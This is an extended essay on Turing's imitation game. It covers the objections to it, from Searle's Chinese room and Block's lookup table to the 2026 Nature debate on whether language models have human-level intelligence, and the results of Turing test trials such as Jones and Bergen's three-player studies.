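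| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers is about 3.141, and an interrogator who saw only the typed figures would find it very hard to tell which machine had produced them. Similarly, a computer imitating a person only has to give answers that some person might have given. It does not have to reproduce what one particular brain would have said, since the interrogator has no copy of that brain to compare it with.

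The example covers only a simple machine whose errors follow a known pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Turing's considerations establish the general claim that a discrete machine can pass the test whenever a continuous one can. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann gave this doubt a mathematical form by showing, partly in work with Eduardo Sontag, that an idealised neural network whose connection strengths are exact real numbers can compute things that no digital computer can.

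The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits in an exact real number, and a physical brain is unlikely to have access to them. Nerve cells are noisy, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that with ordinary kinds of noise in its signals, a network that computes with real numbers can do no more than a machine with a finite number of states. Turing had also observed that everything strictly moves continuously, including the parts of a digital computer, and that engineers can ignore the positions in between. Unless someone finds a process in the brain that depends on unlimited precision, continuity makes imitation harder but doesn't rule it out.

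### Behaviour without rules

Turing agreed that nobody can write down rules that tell a person what to do in every conceivable situation, but he disputed the conclusion that people therefore cannot be machines. For example, one rule might be to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault may light both at once. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later.

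Turing reconstructed the argument as follows. If each man had a definite set of rules by which he regulated his life, he would be no better than a machine. There are no such rules, so men cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, because living by definite rules might be only one way of being a machine. The same reasoning would show that a horse is not an animal, since all dogs are animals and a horse is not a dog.

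One argument holds that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. Turing thought this persuaded people because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the human body, and Turing's example was that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People would not be machines if there were no complete laws of behaviour, but failing to find a complete rule book does not show that there are none. Turing knew of no circumstances in which scientists could say they had searched enough and conclude that no such laws exist.

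Turing set up a small programme on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The programme followed definite laws, but an observer had no practical way of discovering them, so behaviour that looks lawless can come from a very simple machine.

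The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the objection a better foundation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people mostly do not follow rules, even unconsciously. An expert driver or chess player sees at once what matters in a situation and responds to it. A programmer who tries to replace this skill with rules needs further rules to decide when each rule applies and which facts are relevant, and then rules for applying those. People avoid the regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life that already make some things stand out. Dreyfus knew Turing's distinction and replied that the laws of physics would not help a programmer, because a simulation of the brain at that level would be impossibly large.

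Dreyfus was right about much of the research he criticised, in which programmers tried to write down common sense as facts and rules. Learned systems avoid that difficulty. Engineers specify the arithmetic by which a neural network turns an input into an output, and the procedure that adjusts its numbers in response to examples, but they do not write its rules of conduct. The arithmetic is exact and complete, as a law of behaviour would be, but it contains no instruction about what to do when both lights are on. The network is therefore a machine that acts without rules of conduct, which the faulty argument treats as impossible.

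When Dreyfus revised the book in 1992, he accepted that networks did not need explicit rules and shifted his objection to how they learn. Any set of examples fits many generalisations. He argued that a network would settle on the ones people find natural only if it shared enough of their bodies, needs and desires. This is a prediction about performance in unfamiliar situations, so trials such as long conversations with a suspicious interrogator can test it. It is no longer a reason to think, before any trial, that a machine must fail.

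### Extrasensory perception

The last objection is the argument from extrasensory perception, which Turing called "quite a strong one". He wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". In his example, the interrogator holds up playing cards and asks both witnesses to name the suit. A man who is a good telepathic receiver gets 130 right out of 400, while the machine can only guess and gets perhaps 104.

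Guessing would give 100 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The machine's score is therefore ordinary, but guessing would produce a score as high as the man's only about once in 2,000 runs. An interrogator who knew that one witness was telepathic would choose correctly. Turing considered whether the interrogator's psychokinetic powers might act on the machine's random number generator and improve its guesses. As a remedy, he proposed putting the witnesses in a "telepathy-proof room".

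Turing was relying on what looked like careful experimental work. In the 1930s the psychologist J. B. Rhine, at Duke University, had reported thousands of card-guessing trials with scores well above chance. In the 1940s the British mathematician Samuel Soal reported very high scores from two people under what seemed to be strict controls. His results were especially persuasive because he had earlier failed to find the effect.

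Neither body of evidence held up. Critics of Rhine's early trials found that some subjects could have seen or felt the symbols through the cards, and other laboratories failed to repeat his results. In 1978 Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, traced the supposedly random numbers in Soal's records. She found that someone had inserted extra digits into the sequences, and that these mostly coincided with correct guesses. Without them, the scores fell to chance level.

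The most prominent later attempt to demonstrate extrasensory perception came from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 reported evidence of precognition from nine experiments with more than a thousand participants. Other psychologists repeated some of his experiments, in one case with over three thousand people, and found no effect. Turing had conceded that telepathy, if real, would require a change to the rules of the game, but no one running the game today needs the telepathy-proof room he proposed.

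## Objections that doing well in the game would not show thinking

Three of the nine objections that Turing answered in 1950 would let someone deny that a machine thinks even if it played the imitation game perfectly. Later philosophers gave better arguments against inferring thought from good performance. Forecasts about thinking machines need that inference, unlike forecasts about who will win the game.

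### Souls and fears

According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected all of this but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power, because God must be free to give a soul to an elephant, perhaps along with a mutation that gives it a suitable brain. In his view, God could likewise give a soul to a machine. The machine's builders, like parents, would only provide "mansions" for the souls God creates, and would not usurp His power to create them.

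Turing's reply gives a believer reason not to rule out that a machine could have a soul, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has one. A conversation over a teleprinter could not reveal whether God had given it one.

The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly but that it affected most of them. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation, and suggested that they look for it in the transmigration of souls. He was right that dread of a conclusion is no evidence against it. But someone who fears the conclusion may also have a good argument against it, and pointing out the fear does not answer that argument.

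### Jefferson's sonnet

The argument from consciousness came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who later debated with Turing on the radio. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Jefferson refused to agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He granted that a mechanism might signal pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, which he called "an easy contrivance", but denied that any mechanism could feel these emotions.

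Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, people can be sure only of their own thoughts, and each is liable to believe that the others don't think. Turing allowed that this position, solipsism, might be the most logical view to hold, but said that people usually avoid arguing about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson was not a solipsist and expected him to accept the game as a test.

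Turing then imagined an oral examination, or viva voce, of a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The machine agrees that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas "in a way", and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing took Jefferson's phrase "easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. He did not think Jefferson would apply it to a machine that kept up answers like these.

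The examination distinguishes a witness that can discuss a poem from one that can only recite it. It doesn't test for felt emotion, since a witness could give the answer about Pickwick without being fond of him. Machines can now produce the poem easily. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) observes that ChatGPT writes sonnets on demand, but does not accept that this fluency makes it intelligent.

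The charge of solipsism works only against someone who demands certainty. Jefferson, a brain surgeon, could have said that he inferred other people's feelings from their behaviour and from the fact that they had brains like his and grew up much as he did. A machine might behave as people do without having such a brain or upbringing, so he could consistently believe in other people's minds and still doubt the machine's.

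Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious and that trying to localise it leads to something of a paradox, but he thought the question in his paper could be answered without solving the mystery. He was right if the question is whether a machine could play the game well. But whether a machine that plays well is thinking may depend on whether thinking requires consciousness, and Turing gave no argument that it doesn't.

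### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle moved the dispute from feeling to understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. The paper responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, a program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't say so.

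Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, which he can tell apart only by their shapes. He uses a rule book in English to choose which characters to send back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it, or that the characters he sends back are answers. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a programme, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

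He later set the argument out in steps:

1. A programme is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape, or syntax, and not according to what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Someone who thinks about a hamburger is thinking about something, so thoughts have meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough by itself to produce semantics.
4. Therefore, running a programme is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

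Most of the argument has been about whether syntax can produce semantics, the step that the story of the room supports. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the sheets of paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese.

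Defenders of the systems reply can say that the English speaker's head would now contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese without the English speaker knowing it. Searle thought the only reason to believe in this second mind was that it would pass the Turing test, and whether passing shows understanding was the question at issue. He was right that the reply gives no independent evidence of a second mind. But his own evidence against a second mind is that the English speaker doesn't notice one, and the English speaker wouldn't notice it even if the defenders were right.

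Supporters of the robot reply would connect the symbols to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for a hamburger occurs when the robot sees one. Searle said they were conceding that handling symbols is not enough, because they had added causal links with outside objects. He then imagined his room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. A supporter can answer, as in the systems reply, that the robot understands and Searle is only a part of it, so the two replies are stronger together.

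The picture of one man with a rule book also misleads about scale. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A man who did one every second without stopping would need over 6,000 years. People have no experience that would make their intuitions about such a system reliable. This makes the room weaker evidence that syntax can't produce semantics, but it doesn't explain how syntax could.

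Better performance cannot refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the room gives perfect answers. One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, nevertheless declared the argument "in tatters" because of what language models can now do.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) made a similar point. Block first improved the test by considering the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Under this proposal, a machine doesn't qualify by getting lucky or by fooling a gullible interrogator. He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence, because the way it works is clearly not thinking.

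Block imagined a machine whose designers fix a length for the conversation, say an hour of typing, and list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the reply that comes next. Every reply is sensible because a person judged it so in advance. He thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who made the list.

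A keyboard with 30 symbols has room for the alphabet, a space and three punctuation marks. A conversation of 1,000 keystrokes is about 170 words long. The number of possible strings is

30^1,000 = 10^(1,000 × 1.477) ≈ 10^1,477

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store a whole string, a list of all the strings would take up about 10^1,397 universes. Even strings of just 55 keystrokes outnumber the atoms. Most strings are gibberish, and the designers can leave out any in which the machine's own replies are gibberish, but the list would still be far too long to store. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which suggests around 2^1,000, or 10^301, sensible strings of 1,000 keystrokes.

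Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he only needed it to be logically possible, because a definition of thinking has to hold in every imaginable case. His example therefore shows that the test fails as a definition, even in its improved form.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) and asked what a pass would show about a machine that fits inside the universe. Such a machine would need a compact method of producing replies that covers vastly more conversations than it could store. By Shannon's estimate, sensible strings outnumber the atoms in the universe once a conversation exceeds about 266 characters, or some 45 words, and five minutes of typing usually produces more than that. The computer in Turing's forecast, with its 10^9 binary digits, could store only about a million conversations of 1,000 characters.

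Shieber took the term "interactive proof" from computer science. In such a proof, a questioner who can't see how a partner gets its answers asks it unpredictable questions, and each correct answer makes it less likely that the partner is bluffing. The questioner never becomes certain, but can reduce the chance of error as far as he likes by asking more questions. Similarly, a witness that keeps giving sensible answers to unforeseeable questions is very unlikely to be reading its answers from a table.

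Shieber's argument protects the test from Block's machine in all cases that can actually arise, but it doesn't show that every compact method of producing good replies is a form of thinking. Searle's rule book might be compact, so his argument is unaffected. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, goes further and calls the size of the table irrelevant. He argues that once people accept that some unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large such a system must be is an open question, and that language models show it need not be bigger than the universe. That last claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his opponents deny. But Shieber's argument excludes only the table, and Maudlin is right that there may be other ways to reply sensibly without thinking.

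### A test for human upbringing

Robert French accepted that anything that passed a thorough Turing test would be intelligent, but he objected in 1990 that the test detects a human upbringing. He proposed, for example, asking witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. In his analogy, two philosophers live on an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. They test for flight by tracking a seagull on one radar screen and the candidate on another, and the candidate passes if an observer can't tell which screen shows the seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters and bats fail even though they can fly too.

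On this view, questions about cereal names identify witnesses who have lived in a human body among other people, but are useless for telling whether something with a different history is intelligent. Turing had already conceded that a thinking machine could fail the game, and French argued that almost all of them would.

Peter Turney's program suggested that a machine can learn the right associations from text. If so, a pass is weaker evidence of intelligence than French believed. An interrogator who relies on questions about these associations may reject an intelligent witness who has the wrong background, or accept one that has only learned the associations from text.

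### A pass as evidence

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor had already proposed a reading of the test that Block's counterexample does not refute. He treated passing as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, not as a definition of thinking. People attribute thoughts to one another from what they say and do, without examining anyone's brain. The game lets an interrogator sample a very wide range of such behaviour, so a machine that did well in it would give good grounds for concluding that it thinks.

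New facts can undermine inductive evidence. The smell of smoke is good evidence of fire, even though a smoke machine could produce it, and anyone who finds the smoke machine withdraws the conclusion. Moor treats Block's table like the smoke machine. If engineers opened a successful machine and found a table, they should stop believing that it thinks, but the possibility of a table does not make success in the game worthless as evidence.

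Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computer's physical structure, programme and input would always explain its success better than thought would. Moor answered that one explanation does not rule out the other. A complete account of the brain's cells would not show that people don't think, and an account of a computer's circuits may likewise be compatible with saying that it reasons.

### The claim of February 2026

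Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, half a century after Moor, that the evidence had arrived. Their article was an invited comment in *Nature*, and two of its four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers. The four concluded that current language models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they took to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system needs both breadth (ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields). They did not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of working or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these.

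Chen and his co-authors argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they observe that people infer understanding in others from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They add that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. They ask that machines be judged the same way.

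Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, describes three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. A 2025 trial in which interrogators judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time belongs here.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, problem-solving at doctoral level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
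- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The authors held that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the superhuman tier, because hardly any human reaches it and people still count as intelligent.

They also answered ten objections, several of which Turing had met in some form:

| Objection to language models | Answer in the 2026 comment | Counterpart in Turing's paper |
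|---|---|---|
| They only recombine patterns, like parrots | They solve new problems and transfer skills between fields | Machines can "never do anything really new" |
| They have no model of the world | A world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed | None |
| They understand only words | Language carries knowledge about the world, which models can apply elsewhere | None |
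| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech | The game hides the players' bodies |
| They lack agency | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked | Machines cannot "have initiative" |
| They have no sense of self | Intelligence does not require one | Machines cannot be the subject of their own thought |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year | In part, that machines cannot "learn from experience" |
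| They "hallucinate", or assert falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases | Turing's reply that people also give wrong answers |
| They fall short of economic demands | Profit may result from intelligence but does not define it | None |
| Their intelligence is alien | Intelligence need not copy the human kind | A machine's thinking might be very different from a man's |

Chen and his co-authors sometimes answer the same objection differently from Turing. Turing argued that a machine could be the subject of its own thought, whereas they answer that intelligence does not need a sense of self. They also say that it does not need a body or agency. On these points their case depends more on what intelligence requires than on what models can do, and their critics concentrated on those requirements.

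### Disputes over the definition

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the definition circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that requires intelligence. He also finds it too broad, and compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner couldn't use that definition to prove that he had found gold and not pyrite, even if he had. Feser defines intelligence instead as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

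The circularity is easy to fix, since one can list tasks such as proving theorems or translating contracts without using the word "cognitive". The comparison with pyrite is a more serious objection. A list of tasks describes what a system produces, and Searle and Block both argued that output alone does not distinguish thinking from an imitation of it. Another philosopher, Ali Hasan, points out on Daily Nous that the comment's answer about world models conflicts with Searle's argument without addressing it. Searle's room could answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances, because the rule book could cover them.

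Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out an inconsistency in the authors' argument. They define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, they reply that this shows a bias in favour of humans. Story says that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI on the authors' own definition. The inconsistency would matter in practice, because the date at which machines can do "almost all cognitive tasks" depends on whether those tasks include ones that need hands.

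Other critics doubt that there is one thing to measure. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Psychologists base their technical notion of general intelligence on the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this notion. Kenny Easwaran adds on Daily Nous that Turing's idea of universality was about computation, and that no comparable theorem shows that one mind can do whatever any other mind can.

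### Whether a machine's origin counts

Maudlin accepts inference to the best explanation but denies that it supports the conclusion that the machines think, because such an inference has to use all the available information. In his example, a shopper in a grocery shop can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. We know that other people have human brains and that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text. On Daily Nous he says that taking this into account is not a bias.

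Jefferson could have given this answer to the charge of solipsism, and it is the best objection to the 2026 comment. It shows that the same performance can be strong evidence in a person and weaker evidence in a machine, but not that the evidence from a machine is worthless. When asked whether results alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no and pointed to the lookup table. But investigators can find out whether a machine uses such a table, as Moor's reading requires, and language models do not use one.

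Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people have no alternative explanation when they attribute intelligence to one another, because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour. A language model's behaviour does have an alternative explanation, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction, so Vannacci holds that establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does. Engineers often can't retrace how a model reached a particular output, but Vannacci replies in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that a mechanism can be complex without being opaque in principle.

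Stalker made nearly the same objection in 1978, and Moor's answer still applies. If having a mechanism sufficient to explain behaviour ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would show that humans are not intelligent. Vannacci can reply that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so humans count as intelligent whatever neuroscience discovers. But no machine could then meet his requirement, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. He says that AGI is not impossible in principle, yet by his criterion nobody could ever establish that a machine had achieved it. The description of the mechanism is also incomplete. As a contributor to Leiter Reports points out, developers now also train models by having them practise on problems and rewarding answers that can be verified.

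Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Similarly, when humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people frequently withheld judgement or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

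These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one the three authors draw. The difference between people and models was itself a difference in behaviour, which researchers found by looking at the confidence behind the final rating. The experiment shows that matching answers on one task are poor evidence of a matching process, but an interrogator could have discovered the mismatch by asking the right follow-up questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar. Models pass many behavioural tests that psychologists use on people, but small changes to a test can cause them to make mistakes, and what they say sometimes disagrees with what they do. For Chen and his co-authors, such failures may show only that the intelligence is alien. But if every unhuman failure counts as a sign of alien intelligence, no such failure can count against the claim that the models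 are intelligent.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that the comment changes what AGI means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's influential 2007 definition required an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which a high score on a fixed set of questions does not show. Quattrociocchi's group discounted the mathematical proofs that models had produced by then, partly because some of Erdős's problems remained open due to obscurity rather than difficulty. This reason is somewhat weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has solved five problems in the Erdős test, which left out minor ones.

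### Goals and unwritten reasons

Some of the sharpest criticism of the comment concerned agency. Will Conner argues on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them as circumstances change, and that the comment dismisses this without much argument. A contributor to Leiter Reports argues that the system needs goals of its own because a response is intelligent only relative to some goal, and in a truly new situation nobody has specified one in advance. If the user has to choose the goal, the contributor argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user. The contributor adds that the Oracle of Delphi is a poor counterexample, because the Greeks supposed that a god with his own purposes was behind it.

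Another contributor replies that models already set intermediate goals when they work through a problem, and that companies don't want them to develop unpredictable aims of their own because that would be a safety risk. If so, the lack of agency is a design choice. This doesn't settle whether thinking requires agency, but people seem willing to call an adviser intelligent for solving problems that somebody else has chosen.

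The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog Leiter Reports, raises a different objection. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. Language models learn from the opinions, so they apply the stated doctrine, as law students do. Leiter thinks that training on words cannot solve this problem. One reader of the blog asks whether this failure would show a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. Leiter's claim also seems too strong, because scholars such as Leiter have written at length about judges' unstated reasons, and models can learn from those writings. Unlike Searle's objection, Leiter's implies a prediction that researchers could test by comparing models with real judges.

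Feser argues that evidence of this sort could not matter. Audiences know that the magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic because they know the methods are sleight of hand, and no improvement in the show would make real magic a better explanation. Like Searle, he argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, so they can only simulate intelligence. The comparison is open to doubt, because nerve cells also respond to physical signals and not to meanings, yet people think. Feser argues in his book *Immortal Souls* that the human intellect is not wholly material, which brings the dispute back to the theological objection. A reader commenting on his essay asked, much as Turing had, how anyone could know that God would not give a soul to a sufficiently sophisticated robot.

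Another reader asked Feser whether there is any specific behaviour that computers will never show because it requires real intelligence. If he named one, a test could prove him wrong. If there is none, his view is compatible with machines that do every job and prove every theorem, so it gives no reason to change the date in any forecast resolved by an observable result.

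## What happened when the game was played

Turing had proposed waiting until the end of the century to do the experiment, but in 1991 programmers began entering chatbots in a yearly contest, the Loebner Prize. Temtsin and colleagues report that the best chatbot each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program could win silver and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in a three-player game, or gold and $100,000 by passing a harder test with a robot body. The organisers varied the length of the conversations between 5 and 25 minutes. When the contest ended in 2019, no program had won silver or gold.

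### The claim of 2014

A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, got much more attention. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) reports that it fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a contest that the University of Reading organised in London on 7 June 2014. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), there were 30 judges, the conversations lasted five minutes, and a machine had to fool the judges more than 30 per cent of the time. Eugene Goostman therefore fooled ten judges, and would have failed if it had fooled only nine.

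The organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. His own standard was how often judges guessed wrong when the game was played with a man and a woman, which the contest did not measure. Critics also complained that judges could excuse every odd reply because the program posed as a young foreigner.

### Single witnesses and small samples

In 2023 an online game called "Human or Not?" gave players two minutes to chat with a stranger and decide whether it was a person or a large language model. More than 1.5 million people played. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they were right in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a bot. Temtsin and colleagues note that the design was flawed because each player was also being judged and could pretend to be a bot to mislead the other player.

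Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran more controlled two-player games. When each model was instructed to play a character, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77 per cent. But an interrogator who questions a single witness can compare the replies only with a general idea of how people write.

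Models of that generation did poorly in three-player games. In one small trial, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Its author calculated that the model had a 0.98 per cent probability of passing, but this is actually the chance that ten guesses would include exactly nine right ones (10/1,024). Such a low chance is good evidence that the interrogators were not guessing.

### Jones and Bergen's three-player games

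Jones and Bergen report the largest three-player study in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in 2025 and published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

The interrogator had five minutes to exchange typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, at the same time on a split screen. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and neither witness saw the other's conversation. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that its speed would not give it away. At the end, the interrogator chose which witness was human and gave a reason. The players were 126 San Diego psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played four games as interrogator and four as witness. After exclusions,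 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple handwritten rules, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

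| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4o did no better than a program about sixty years older, but it played without that persona, and a different one had made it very convincing in the two-player games.

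Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. Bored interrogators who picked at random would also produce a rate of 50 per cent, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators recognised ELIZA in 77 per cent of its games, which shows they were not picking at random. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50 per cent of its games in both groups. The case for LLaMA is weaker, because undergraduates chose it as the human in 49 games out of 108, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent.

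Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than chance, so they could tell it from a person but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

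### Which questions worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the sum and the chess problem in Turing's sample dialogue. Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective at telling models from people, and models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love and feeling the wind on one's face.

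The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few people did either, so it isn't clear whether the tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know. Turing had expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy would not give it away. Some of the people ELIZA fooled had reasoned similarly, deciding that no AI would be so rude.

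The undergraduates did better than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to eat. However, they also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Knowing how language models work, or using chatbots often, made no consistent difference to accuracy.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

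### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third study with longer games, because five minutes shared between two conversations leaves little time for probing. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, and all 396 games lasted a full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

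LLaMA's results are the best evidence of what the extra time did, because its persona and the source of participants stayed the same. It had won 65 per cent of the five-minute games on Prolific, and chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one seen in the longer games about one time in nine. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but they still couldn't reliably pick out the human.

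### The New Zealand trial

Temtsin and colleagues ran their games at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch and tried to follow Turing's text as closely as possible. Each interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witness sat in another. The interrogators practised beforehand, played only one game each and took as long as they liked. At the end, they stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts about machines. The benchmark came from a parallel set of games in which a man pretended to be a woman.

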